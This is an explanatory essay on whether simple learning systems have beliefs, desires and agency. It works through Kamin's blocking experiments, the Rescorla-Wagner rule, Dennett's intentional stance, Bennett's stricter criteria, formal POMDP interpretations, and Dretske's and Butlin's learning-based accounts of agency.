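# When a simple learning system can be said to have agency, beliefs and desires, and how to test it

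## Blocking, overshadowing and the question they raise

A dog learns to run to the door at the sound of keys, and a rat learns to press a bar that delivers food. People tend to describe such behaviour as they would describe one another's. They say that the dog believes its owner is home, and that the rat presses the bar because it wants the food. Philosophers and psychologists have argued for centuries over whether such descriptions are true of other creatures or only convenient. The argument is hardest to settle for very simple learning systems, because some of them learn in a way that looks like prediction, though few people would say they have minds.

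Psychologists distinguish Pavlovian conditioning from instrumental learning. In Pavlovian conditioning, the learner picks up that one event signals another, and the outcome arrives whatever the learner does. Someone who lives beside a level crossing learns to expect a train when the bell rings, and the train comes whether or not they cover their ears. In instrumental learning, the outcome depends on what the learner does. A child learns that pressing a doorbell brings somebody to the door, and that nobody comes without the press. Thorwart and Livesey (2016), in *Three Ways That Non-associative Knowledge May Affect Associative Learning Processes*, describe the learner as linking a cue with an outcome in Pavlovian conditioning, and an action with its circumstances and consequences in instrumental learning.

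### Kamin's blocking experiment

For much of the twentieth century, the textbook account of Pavlovian conditioning was that a learner comes to respond to a cue if the cue is presented close in time to an outcome often enough. In *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, Leon Kamin (1967) asked what happens when two cues are presented together and the learner has already learned about one of them.

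Kamin first trained hungry rats for about ten hours to press a bar for food, until they pressed at a steady rate. Then, while they were pressing, a noise, a light or both came on for three minutes and ended in a half-second electric shock. This happened four times in each two-hour session. The rats could neither cause nor prevent the shock, so the learning under study was Pavlovian. The bar pressing was instrumental, but it served only to measure that learning, because a rat that has learned that a cue precedes shock presses less while the cue is on. Kamin divided the number of presses during the cue by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. This "suppression ratio" is .50 if the rat keeps pressing at its usual rate and 0 if it stops altogether.

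Each group had between 8 and 20 rats. The last column gives the median ratio when the light came on alone for the first time at the end.

| Group | First phase | Second phase | Ratio to the light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | none | noise and light together, 8 shocks | .05 |
| Blocked | noise, 16 shocks | noise and light together, 8 shocks | .45 |
| Noise only | noise, 24 shocks | none | .44 |
| Reversed order | noise and light together, 8 shocks | noise, 16 shocks | .25 |

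The control rats almost stopped pressing when they saw the light. The blocked rats hardly reacted, although they had seen the light end in shock exactly as many times. They reacted no more than rats that had never been shocked after the light. This effect is called blocking, which is weak learning about a new cue when another cue already predicts the outcome.

Pairing cannot explain the result, because the control and blocked groups both had eight pairings of the same light and shock, with the same timing. The extra experience of noise and shock is not enough to explain it either. The reversed-order rats had that experience after the light-shock pairings, and they learned more about the light than the blocked rats did, even though they were tested four days after last seeing it. In *"Attention-like" Processes in Classical Conditioning*, Kamin also exchanged the roles of light and noise, and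 the light blocked learning about the noise. He concluded there that "mere temporal contiguity" with the outcome does not suffice for conditioning.

Kamin's data show that the blocked rats noticed the light, at least the first time it appeared with the noise, contrary to his own first guess. Across 153 rats that had already had 16 trials with the noise, the median ratio rose from .02 to .15 on the trial that introduced a second cue, before they could have learned anything about that cue from the shock. Rats also used the light when it was informative. In one group, the noise and light together were followed by no shock. After a single such trial, these rats had largely resumed pressing during the combination (.31), while rats that heard the noise alone without shock had not (.02).

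More telling are the manipulations that weaken or remove the block:

- After only four trials of noise, the block was partial, with a ratio to the light of .26.
- When the noise sounded twelve times without shock before the joint trials, the rats learned about the light normally. When it did so after the joint trials, the block stayed.
- When the shock jumped from 1 to 4 milliamps at the start of the joint trials, the rats learned about the light (.14). When it had been 4 milliamps all along, they mostly did not (.36).

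On this evidence, how much an animal learns about a new cue depends on how well the old cue already predicts the outcome when the new one is introduced. Kamin proposed that an outcome produces learning only if it "surprises" the animal and so sets off some "mental work", though he did not claim to know what that work was.

People show the same pattern. In a task that Thorwart and Livesey describe, participants first learn that a patient has an allergic reaction after eating apples. They then learn that the patient also reacts after eating apples with beans, and after eating carrots with dates. Participants rate beans as a less likely cause of the reaction than carrots or dates, although each of the three foods came before a reaction equally often. Researchers disagree about whether participants reach this judgement by association or by reasoning.

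### Overshadowing

Overshadowing, unlike blocking, does not require earlier training. In overshadowing, an animal learns less about a cue trained together with another cue than about the same cue trained alone. Pavlov had described this decades before Kamin tested it in rats that had learned about neither cue beforehand. Kamin paired a light and a faint, 50-decibel noise together with shock for eight trials. Tested separately, the light gave a ratio of .03 and the noise .42. Rats could learn about the noise perfectly well when it was trained alone, but when Kamin went on to train these rats with only the noise, they learned about it no faster than rats with no previous training.

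He suspected that overshadowing was a small-scale form of blocking, in which the rat learns quickly about the stronger cue and the shock stops being a surprise before the rat has learned about the weaker one. A further experiment fits this idea. Rats learn quickly about any of these cues when the shock is 4 milliamps, so they don't learn about one much sooner than the other. With that shock, overshadowing disappeared, and the light and the faint noise each stopped the pressing almost completely. If overshadowing depended only on how loud the noise was relative to the brightness of the light, changing the shock would not have removed it.

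### The Rescorla-Wagner rule

Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner (1972), in *A theory of Pavlovian conditioning*, turned the notion of surprise into arithmetic. In the simplified form that Rescorla (2003), in *Contemporary Study of Pavlovian Conditioning*, later used, the rule is:

ΔV = k × (λ − ΣV)

V is the associative strength of a cue, a number for how strongly the cue predicts the outcome. ΔV is the change in V on one trial, and ΣV is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present on that trial. λ (lambda) is the greatest total strength that the trial's outcome can support, and is 0 if no outcome comes. The learning rate, k, is a fraction between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the gap between λ and ΣV the learner closes on each trial. *PALMS* (Fixman, Abati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fuller version, which splits k into two factors, one for how noticeable the cue is and one for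 how noticeable the outcome is.

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the outcome that occurs and the outcome predicted from all the cues present. The rule is distinctive because it uses this combined prediction. Some earlier mathematical models compared the outcome with the strength of each cue separately, so the other cues present did not affect learning about a second cue.

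Suppose k is 0.5 and λ is 1. Cue A comes before the outcome four times by itself, and then A and B come before it together.

| Trial | Cues | ΣV before | Error | A after | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 3 | A | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0 |
| 4 | A | 0.875 | 0.125 | 0.9375 | 0 |
| 5 | A and B | 0.9375 | 0.0625 | 0.969 | 0.031 |

On the fifth trial B gains half of 0.0625, which is about 0.031. For a control learner that meets A and B together without the earlier training, the error on that trial is 1, so B gains 0.5, sixteen times as much as in the blocked learner.

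Further joint trials will not strengthen B, because after trial 5 the two strengths add up to exactly 1 and the error is zero. Kamin found the same pattern: 24 joint trials instead of 8 left the ratio to the light at .45. With a more sensitive test, he also found that the block was not quite total, and that a single joint trial produced as much learning about the light as eight did. This matches the worked example, where B gains a little on the first joint trial and nothing afterwards.

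The rule also gives results in the right direction for the other manipulations. If A's training stops after one trial, when its strength is 0.5, B ends at 0.25, which is a partial block. If A is presented without the outcome before the joint trials until its strength is back near zero, B gains strength as it would in a control. If this is done after the joint trials instead, B's strength doesn't change, because the rule alters only the cues that are present. If λ is doubled to 2 when B is introduced, to represent the stronger shock, B gains 0.53 on its first trial.

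The rule explains overshadowing without an extra assumption. If A and B are trained together from the start, each gains 0.5 on the first trial. Their sum is then 1, so the error is zero and both stay at 0.5, whereas a cue trained alone reaches 0.9375 after four trials. If one cue is more noticeable, it gains a larger share. With learning rates of 0.5 for a light and 0.1 for a faint noise, the light ends near 0.83 and the noise near 0.17. The rule explains less well why overshadowing disappears with a strong shock. A stronger shock raises the total, but the noise still gets one-sixth of it, and the rule does not determine whether one-sixth of a larger total is enough to stop a rat pressing.

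The rule also predicts, counterintuitively, that cues can lose strength even when the outcome still follows them every time. Suppose two cues are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then presented together with the same single outcome. Their strengths sum to 2, so the error is minus 1 and both cues should lose strength. Rescorla reports an experiment by Lattal and Nakajima that supports this prediction. Rats learned that a light and each of two sounds signalled a food pellet. The light and one of the sounds then came on together, followed by the usual pellet. Afterwards the rats put their heads into the food tray much less often for that sound than for the other one. More pairings had produced less responding, which is strong evidence against the pairing account.

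Rescorla called the rule oversimplified and "demonstrably incorrect in many ways". It predicts that two cues trained together will change by equal amounts because they share an error, but in some of his experiments they did not. In rival theories, attention to a cue changes with experience, though the theories differ on whether reliable or uncertain cues attract more of it. But Fixman and colleagues still treat the 1972 rule as the baseline against which theorists compare newer models. Its influence also extends well beyond research on rats. Siegel and Allan (1996), in *The widespread influence of the Rescorla-Wagner model*, point out that it is mathematically equivalent to a standard rule for training simple artificial networks, and experimenters have reported blocking even in spinal cords cut off from the brain.

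### Is the expectation a belief?

ΣV is a sum of associative strengths, but researchers also describe it in mental terms. *Mini-Review* (Holland and Schiffino, 2016) treats it as what the learner expected, defining prediction error as the difference between received and expected events. Rescorla goes further and writes of an animal that compares its "current knowledge of the world" with new experience. The arithmetic is the same under all these descriptions, so it cannot show which of them is literally true. To decide that, we need to know what words like "expected" and "knowledge" mean.

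Intentionality, as philosophers use the term, is the property of being about something. A belief that the kettle is hot is about the kettle, and so is a wish that the kettle were hot. The term does not refer to doing something on purpose.

A belief is a state that represents how things are, and a desire is a state that represents an outcome as something to bring about. Both can have the same content, since someone may believe that the window is open or want it to be open. If the window is shut, the belief is mistaken and should change, but the desire isn't mistaken, and the window has to change to satisfy it. Ordinary explanations of behaviour combine the two. For example, someone turns the window handle because she wants fresh air and believes that turning it will let some in.

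Agency is the capacity to act, as opposed to merely moving or being moved. A swimmer acts when she dives into the pool, but not when a friend pushes her in. Accounts differ on what agency requires, particularly on whether it needs beliefs and desires of the kind just described.

Consciousness is separate from all four. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* also treats animal thought and animal consciousness as two sets of problems. A suppression ratio measures a rat's behavior and doesn't show whether the rat has subjective experience. The same is true of the later, subtler tests of what animals learn about their own actions.

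In the eighteenth century, David Hume took a belief to be a lively idea that past experience has associated with a present one, and reason to be a disposition to form such associations. On those definitions, Kamin's rats have beliefs and may even reason. The usual reply, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, is that believing something means taking it to be the case, and a person can have a vivid idea without doing that. Someone who looks down a railway line and then shuts their eyes can picture the rails meeting in the distance without believing that they meet. By the same reasoning, a light could bring shock to a rat's mind, in whatever sense rats have minds, without the rat representing that shock is coming.

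Yet ΣV is more like a belief than a passing image is, because it concerns a particular outcome, can be wrong, and changes in response to the error. It was wrong for the rats that met two fully trained cues and got one pellet. Desire is harder to find. The strength of the outcome enters the rule through λ, but nothing in the rule marks an outcome as something to seek or avoid, and the same equation is used for pellets and shocks. The rule also has no term for what the learner does. Kamin's rats could not affect the shock, and a system could run the Rescorla-Wagner rule perfectly without doing anything. The rule contains an expectation, in some sense of the word, which raises the question of whether that expectation is a belief and whether a system that has it acts.

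## The view that predictive success justifies talk of beliefs and desires

One answer is that the rat's expectation is a belief if treating it as one helps people predict what the rat will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended a general version of this view in *True Believers* (1981). He held that a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour, in a wide range of situations, by treating it as a rational agent, and that nothing further is required. The idea goes back to his *Intentional Systems* (1971), which opens with the concept of a system whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs to it.

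### The intentional stance

Dennett starts from the ways in which people predict things. Sometimes they use physics, as a cook does who knows what happens to a pot left too long on the burner. Sometimes they rely on what a thing is designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at how it is set, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, although this stops working if the clock is broken. Dennett calls these methods the physical stance and the design stance. When a thing is too complicated for either, people take the intentional stance, which has three steps:

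1. Decide what the system ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose. Dennett's working rule is to credit it with all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available.
2. Decide what it ought to want. For people, the list begins with survival, absence of pain, food and comfort.
3. Predict that it will act to get what it wants, in the light of what it believes.

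In one of Dennett's examples, an observer hears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking someone who is bringing the boss home to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The observer predicts that within an hour a car will stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. A physicist from Mars who tracked every particle could predict the same thing, but would have to calculate, among much else, how the car would slow down at a junction five miles away.

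The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that Martians who could predict people by physics alone wouldn't need to treat them as believers, just as engineers don't need to treat thermostats that way, so perhaps people are believers only to less intelligent observers. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something real. A stockbroker can order 500 shares using many different finger movements and tones of voice, with the same effect on the market. Someone who followed only the particles wouldn't see what these actions have in common. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works on a given system is an objective fact.

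### Dennett on the thermostat

The stance works on many things. Dennett applies it to mammals, spiders and clams, and also to the thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. He is willing to grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, for instance that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on.

He then withdraws most of this. A thermostat has no concept of heat or a boiler. With a different sensor and switch, the same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. Its internal state is about a boiler only because somebody has connected it to one.

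Dennett next imagines improving the device. It gets an eye that can pick out shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is cold. It can also choose its own fuel and check the weather stripping. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do unaltered and makes it more definite what its internal states are about. Dennett argues that no step in this series suddenly turns a mere mechanism into a thing that represents the world. In his view, a thermostat and a person differ in degree, but by so much that understanding one is little help in understanding the other.

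A system that runs the Rescorla-Wagner rule would rank slightly above the thermostat on this scale. It can learn new predictors and ignore redundant ones, which no thermostat does. But its states could be given a new meaning about as easily as the thermostat's, since an associative strength of 0.9 is about shock only because the experimenter connected shock to that input.

### Bennett's stricter rule

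The philosopher Jonathan Bennett agreed with Dennett on most of this but thought he was too willing to attribute beliefs and desires to thermostats. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett points out that a single physical generalisation, that the switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70, covers everything a thermostat does. Saying that the thermostat also wants the room at 68 reveals no pattern that the physical description misses. He concludes that the claim about wanting is false, not just unhelpful.

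*How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?* (Bennett, 1990) gives a rule for attributing beliefs. Roughly, an observer may credit an animal with the belief that P only if the observer needs the concept of P to say what the occasions of some behaviour have in common. If something simpler picks out the same occasions, such as one smell or one shape in the visual field, the observer should not attribute the belief. Bennett imagines a sea creature that waves its tentacles and draws them to its mouth whenever it detects a trace of a certain chemical. The chemical accounts for every occasion, so there is no reason to say that the creature thinks it is about to get food.

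*How to read minds in behavior* (Bennett, 1991) gives the contrasting case of an animal that utters a certain cry whenever it sees a dark patch in a clear sky. To test whether this is a fixed response to dark patches, an experimenter varies the circumstances and finds that dozens of quite different sights, sounds and smells produce the same cry. These stimuli may have nothing in common, or they may share a faint smell that the experimenter had overlooked, in which case a simple response explains the cry after all. The third possibility is that they have only one thing in common, which is that each gives the animal evidence of a predator nearby. Bennett says that the animal thinks there is a predator in this third case only. The animal can give the same cry every time, provided the evidence that prompts it varies. It can also sometimes be wrong, because an occasion still counts if it resembles,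 to the animal's senses, occasions on which the belief would be true.

Bennett adds the condition that the pattern must not be a coincidence, because a coincidental pattern can be real and still explain nothing. Suppose a man called Joe hates about forty cities, for forty unconnected reasons, and they happen to be exactly the cities he knows whose governments have a ward system. This gives no reason to expect Joe to hate the next such city. Likewise, if an animal's many ways of getting food had come together in one body by coincidence, "it wants food" would not help anyone predict another way it gets food. Bennett thinks two things can rule out coincidence: evolution, which keeps mechanisms because they get food, and the animal's ability to learn from experience.

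Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, reduces the rules that Dennett offered in "Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology" to two. Researchers should assume that an animal does what it thinks will get it what it wants, and they should not credit it with more of a mind than its behaviour calls for, which is a form of Morgan's Canon. Bennett accepts both rules, but he thinks they leave a researcher with nothing to do except hope that no colleague thinks of a simpler explanation. His own rule is to look for one in some sensory feature shared by all the occasions on which the animal behaves that way. The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson similarly demanded that anyone who offers a mental explanation state the conditions under which they would reject it.

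### Does blocking meet the rule?

Considered on its own, a rat from Kamin's experiment gives us no more reason to attribute beliefs than the creature with the tentacles does. The rat presses the lever less whenever the noise comes on. The same kind of sound always produces the same change in movement, so by Bennett's rule there are no grounds for saying that the rat thinks a shock is coming.

Blocking makes the case harder because it shows that pairing with shock doesn't distinguish the effective cues from the rest. A system might be trained with dozens of cues, including lights, smells and vibrations, and react to each one that gave it new information about shock while largely ignoring those that were paired with shock but redundant. The effective cues share no sensory feature. They seem to be united by being evidence of shock, which is the kind of unity Bennett asks for.

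However, the same reactions can be described without mentioning what the system thinks. It reacts whenever ΣV, the summed strength of the cues present, passes a certain level. Bennett allows that one mechanism can govern many different responses if they differ only in the settings of a few adjustable parameters, and a Rescorla-Wagner learner looks like such a mechanism, with the cue strengths as its settings. This seems decisive against attributing beliefs to a learner with two or three cues, but it is less clear for one with thousands, and Bennett treats the question as a matter of degree.

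A second difficulty arises however many cues there are. For Bennett, beliefs about means to ends are the ones that connect directly with behaviour, and an observer can attribute other beliefs, such as that a predator is near, only through these. Kamin's rats could not affect the shock, so pressing less only lost them food. A rational agent that wanted to eat, expected the shock and knew it could do nothing about it would have kept pressing. To predict the rats' behaviour correctly from the intentional stance, an observer has to add something, perhaps a desire to keep still when danger is near or a false belief that pressing brings on the shock. The blocking result doesn't favour either addition over the other.

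### Checking an interpretation step by step

Dennett and Bennett rely on judgement to decide whether an interpretation fits. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, replace that judgement with a calculation. They assume an observer already knows how a machine works inside, and ask whether those workings are consistent with the machine having beliefs and acting rationally on them. They don't consider whether talk of beliefs improves anyone's predictions.

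Their machine has internal states. On each step it receives an input and moves to a new state, possibly with an element of chance, and its output depends only on the state it is in. An observer interprets it as follows:

1. Choose some hidden states, which are facts about an imagined world that the machine cannot observe directly.
2. Assign to each internal state of the machine a belief, meaning a probability for each hidden state.
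3. Specify how the hidden states change, how they give rise to the machine's inputs, and what reward each action earns in each hidden state.
4. Check the beliefs. Whenever an input moves the machine to a new state, the belief assigned to that state must be the one that Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, yields from the old belief and the input.
5. Check the actions. In every state, the machine's output must be the action with the highest expected reward over time, given the belief assigned to that state.

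The imagined world and its rewards form a partially observable Markov decision process, the "POMDP" of the title. Biehl and Virgo propose the term "agent" for a machine together with an interpretation that passes both checks. They regard a machine that passes only the check on beliefs as a reasoner without goals, which is close to what the Rescorla-Wagner rule seemed to describe. But they require exact Bayesian updating, so a learner that only approximates it doesn't qualify.

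A very simple machine can show how this works. At each step, a light comes on to its left or right. A left light puts the machine in state L and a right light puts it in state R, whatever its previous state. It moves left in L and right in R.

Let the hidden states be "food on the left" and "food on the right". Suppose that the food lands on a random side at each step, and that the light comes on at the same side as the food 80 per cent of the time. After a left light, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the food is on the left:

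(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

So the observer assigns L a belief of 0.8 that the food is on the left, and R a belief of 0.2. The check on beliefs succeeds, because the food's earlier position is irrelevant and a left light leads to 0.8 from either state. If reaching the food earns a reward of 1, moving left in state L earns 0.8 on average and moving right earns 0.2. The machine's moves don't affect where the food lands next, so moving left is optimal in L and the check on actions succeeds too.

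Not every interpretation passes. Suppose instead that the food stays where it is nine times in ten. If being in L means believing with probability 0.8 that the food is on the left, the probability that it will be on the left at the next step, before the light comes on, is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A second left light should raise that to about 0.92. But the machine keeps track of only the last light, so it is still in L, to which the observer has assigned 0.8. The interpretation fails because it requires a belief that builds up over several lights, which this machine cannot have.

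Many other stories do pass. Here are three for the same machine, each with the food landing at random.

| Light on the food's side | Belief in L that food is on the left | What earns the reward | Expected reward in L, moving left / right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 0.8 | reaching the food | 0.8 / 0.2 |
| 60% of the time | 0.6 | reaching the food | 0.6 / 0.4 |
| 20% of the time | 0.2 | avoiding the food | 0.8 / 0.2 |

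In the last row, the machine "wants" to avoid food and "thinks" that the light is usually wrong, but it behaves exactly as it does in the first row. Any accuracy above one half would fit the behaviour as well as 80 per cent does, so there are infinitely many such interpretations, even if we consider only those about food.

Biehl and Virgo prove that machines with consistent interpretations exist by building one whose single internal number serves as its degree of belief. They don't count the interpretations a machine can have. They stress that the beliefs in an interpretation need only be consistent, and may be quite wrong about the machine's surroundings.

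### Goals for any behaviour at all

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) considers only a system's behaviour, meaning the probability of each output after any history of inputs and outputs, and not its internal workings. It pairs this behaviour with an imagined environment containing a success signal that the system never sees. If no other behaviour would have a higher probability of succeeding at least once, an observer may attribute to the system the belief that it is in that environment and the goal of succeeding there.

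They find that every system has at least one such interpretation. Some are trivial. For example, a machine that chooses its moves by tossing a coin is optimal in a world where its moves don't affect success. So they also ask when a goal and a set of beliefs make one behaviour the only optimal one. This is possible exactly when the behaviour is deterministic, meaning that the same history always leads to the same output. If a random mixture of two behaviours is optimal, each of the two must be optimal by itself, so the mixture is never the only optimal choice. For any deterministic behaviour, one can construct an environment in which any departure from it makes success impossible.

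The theorem applies to a Rescorla-Wagner learner that responds whenever ΣV passes a fixed level, because that learner is deterministic. It also applies to a learner that only counts pairings and never shows blocking, so the existence of an interpretation cannot distinguish the two.

McGregor and colleagues say that many interpretations usually fit the same behaviour, even when that behaviour is the only optimal one under each interpretation, and that these interpretations can be "of very different character". They regard this as a strength because it captures Dennett's idea that taking the stance is a choice. In the companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), they say the same of Biehl and Virgo's approach. They also question whether anyone can in principle tell agents from non-agents by behaviour in this way.

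### Does the view admit too much?

Dennett raised this objection to his own view, using the lectern he was speaking from as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If this successful prediction is enough to show that the lectern has beliefs and desires, then everything has them.

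Dennett answers that taking the stance towards the lectern gives people no predictive power they didn't already have. They knew that it would stay where it was, and chose the beliefs and desires to match. The same answer applies to the made-to-measure environments, because nobody can write one down without first knowing everything the system will do. So the theorem doesn't refute Dennett, who never claimed that the mere existence of an interpretation was enough. It does show how much his view depends on the requirement of useful prediction, which the mathematics doesn't yet include. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't determine which of the permitted interpretations is better or more natural. They suspect that this depends on limits on memory and other resources.

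The thermostat still counts as a believer under Dennett's answer, because treating it as one helps people who know nothing about its wiring predict what it will do. Dennett accepts this and calls it a believer of the most minimal kind. Bennett excludes the thermostat, and he would also exclude the light-following machine, because "it moves towards the last light" describes everything the machine does.

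The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that Bennett's condition excludes too much, since it may still be right to say that a creature wants flies even if it has only one way of catching them. Bennett replies that it depends on what triggers the creature's movement. If one kind of stimulus always triggers one kind of movement, he sees no strong intuitive case for crediting the creature with thoughts. If many different clues lead to the same movement, the creature satisfies his condition anyway. This reply is fair, and for very simple learners Bennett's condition is more useful than Dennett's degrees, because it gives an experimenter something to look for, while Dennett's degrees leave open how much predictive gain is enough.

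### Trading beliefs against desires

The other main objection is that an observer can't infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour without knowing its desires, or its desires without knowing its beliefs. An animal that climbs a tree may want food and believe there is food at the top, or it may want to get warm and believe there is a fire up there. An observer who can adjust both the belief and the desire can make almost any pair fit the behaviour, as in the first and last rows of the table for the light-following machine.

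Bennett replies that an observer who studies the animal over time cannot freely adjust both the beliefs and the desires attributed to it. What the animal believes must depend in a regular way on what it has perceived. Its basic desires must stay the same, change slowly, or change for reasons the observer can detect. For example, an animal that wanted food an hour ago may have eaten its fill since. The attributed belief and desire must fit these limits and also predict what the animal does next. This rules out the belief that there is a fire in the treetop unless the animal had evidence of one.

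If the observer knows that the light has been on the food's side 80 per cent of the time, Dennett's rule of attributing the truths that experience makes available excludes the last row of the table, in which the machine believes that the light is usually wrong. Neither formal account requires the imagined world to resemble the real one, which is a large part of why both permit so many interpretations.

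Even with the restriction, beliefs and goals can be hard to separate. McGregor and colleagues describe an agent that needs to succeed only once and cannot tell whether it has. Nine times in ten it succeeds on the first step and arrives in situation X, where action A would bring a second, useless success. Otherwise it fails and arrives in situation Y, where only action B brings success. The agent should always choose B, because B guarantees at least one success and A gives only a 0.9 chance of one. An observer who saw only the choice of B could easily conclude that the agent thinks it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely.

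Dennett accepts that two interpretations may sometimes be equally good and better than any others, and says that there is then no further fact about which is correct. Bennett agrees that some of this indeterminacy is unavoidable but doubts that it threatens the whole enterprise. Dennett thinks the problem is negligible in practice for human beings, and he borrows an analogy with code-breaking from the computer scientist John McCarthy. The longer a coded message is, the smaller the chance that two unrelated decipherings will both make sense of it. By the same analogy, the problem is worst for the simplest learners, because their behaviour is like a very short message. A tester can get more behaviour to interpret by giving the learner more than one thing to do and by changing what it wants, for instance by letting it eat its fill, without changing what it has learned.

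## The view that learning from consequences makes an agent

Dennett and Bennett both judge a system by the patterns in its behaviour. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave more weight to how the system came to behave that way. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988) and "Machines, Plants and Animals: The Origins of Agency" (1999), he argued that a system acts only when thought governs its behaviour, and that this can happen only in a system that has learned.

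### How an internal state becomes a belief

Dretske started from a problem about explanation. A man walks into the kitchen because he wants a drink and thinks there is a beer in the fridge, but also because nerve signals make his muscles contract. If biologists could trace every signal, the belief would seem to have nothing left to explain.

Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, illustrate Dretske's solution with a thermostat wired to a garage door. On a warm day, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, which starts the motor that opens the door. Dretske calls this the triggering cause. He calls whatever explains why the thermostat is wired to the garage door, and not to the furnace or the doorbell, the structuring cause. Perhaps the owner found that opening the door cools the house, or perhaps he wired it that way as a joke.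 In Dretske's view, nerve signals trigger a creature's movement, while what a belief is about helps explain why the creature is "wired" as it is.

He also distinguishes indicating from representing. One thing indicates another if the two are strongly correlated. A wide fifth ring in a tree trunk indicates that the tree grew fast in its fifth year and, in dry country, that the year was wet. Nobody has to make any use of the ring for this to be true. A state represents a condition only if it has the function of indicating it. Lockery and Stich show how a rat's internal state could acquire such a function:

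1. A light comes on in the cage from time to time. Some state of the rat's visual system, C, occurs when the light is on. C indicates the light but doesn't yet make the rat do anything in particular.
2. Sooner or later the rat happens to press a lever while the light is on, and food arrives. Pressing in the dark brings nothing.
3. After more rewards of this kind, C starts to cause pressing.
4. C gained this control, when other internal states did not, because it occurs when the light is on, and pressing paid only then.
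5. That C indicates the light is therefore part of the reason why the rat now presses. C has acquired the function of indicating the light, and Dretske counts it as a belief, or at least a "proto-belief".

The fourth step matters most because Dretske thought that what a belief means must help explain behavior. A shouted warning can set off an avalanche, but the meaning of the words plays no part in causing it. In the trained rat, what C indicates does affect what the rat does.

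In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) condenses the account into three conditions. The system has internal states that correlate with some feature of its environment, it learns to produce a certain output when it is in those states, and it learns this partly because of the correlation. An output with this history is an action, and anything that performs actions is an agent.

### Why plants and thermostats don't count

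The metal strip in an ordinary thermostat indicates the temperature and has the function of doing so. But the thermostat didn't learn anything, because an engineer gave the strip that function and used their own understanding of the strip to wire it. Dretske's example of a plant is the scarlet gilia, whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. The plant must have some internal state that tracks the season, but it didn't learn to change colour in response to that state.

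Dennett asked why learning should make something an agent when evolution and design cannot. The gilia's internal state presumably controls the colour of its flowers partly because of what the state indicates, but this connection arose through evolution over many generations. One reply is that, without the learning requirement, plants and thermostats would be agents. Butlin finds this unsatisfying and suggests that an agent needs some independence from the information that went into making it, but he admits that a full justification would take more than this. The requirement therefore rests largely on people's reluctance to call a thermostat an agent.

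Dretske attributes belief-like states more readily than Bennett does. He credits a rat with a proto-belief when it has learned to press a lever at one particular light, even though it always makes the same response to the same stimulus. Lockery and Stich think he has identified a kind of representation that is useful in animal psychology and fits what physiologists know about conditioning, but they think it is a poor model of human belief.

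### Butlin's objection and repair

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions count too many systems as agents, even with the learning requirement. His example is AlexNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. Its makers trained it by supervised learning, in which a system produces an answer, receives the correct one and adjusts itself to reduce the difference. After enough pictures, some pattern of activity inside AlexNet correlates with pandas, and training has made that pattern cause the output "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets all three conditions, yet it pursues no goal. It does have a function, but that isn't enough to make it an agent, since a heart also has a function and isn't an agent.

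Butlin contrasts this with reinforcement learning, in which a system must discover which outputs bring more reward. It differs in that the reward doesn't indicate what the system should have done, and the system's outputs affect its later inputs. To do well, the system may have to give up a reward now to reach a situation where larger ones are available.

One of Butlin's examples of a method that can learn this is Q-learning. The system stores a value, Q, for each action in each situation, and after acting it changes that value in proportion to an error:

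error = R + γ × Q(next) − Q(now)

R is the reward just received, and Q(now) is the stored value of the action just taken. Q(next) is the stored value of the best action in the new situation, and γ (gamma) is a number, usually below 1, that discounts later rewards. The formula resembles the prediction error in the Rescorla-Wagner rule, but it gives values to actions and includes the value of the next situation.

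Suppose a learner stands at a fork. The left path has one crumb and ends there. The right path has no crumbs but leads to a room with ten. Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, let all values start at 0, and let the learner correct half of the error at each update. It goes right on three trips.

| Trip | Error for turning right | Value of turning right afterwards | Value of eating in the room afterwards |
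|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 8.75 |

By the end of the second trip, turning right has a higher value than turning left could ever reach with its single crumb. Turning right never brings a crumb by itself, but credit for the food has passed back to it because it made the food reachable.

Butlin's repaired account requires the learning process to be sensitive to this kind of instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs change later inputs and work to increase some form of feedback over a whole series of interactions, and AlexNet's training does neither.

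The two halves of this requirement have to go together. A robot programmed with an efficient route through one maze would make movements that serve a later end, but it wouldn't have learned them. An engineer could also use supervised learning to make a system copy everything a reinforcement learner does. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because instrumental value shaped the original's training but affected the copy only through the examples it learned from. He also holds that a reinforcement learner remains an agent after its engineers switch off its learning, because the right kind of learning produced its outputs. On this view, two systems could behave identically from now on although only one is an agent, so a tester would need to know how each system learned.

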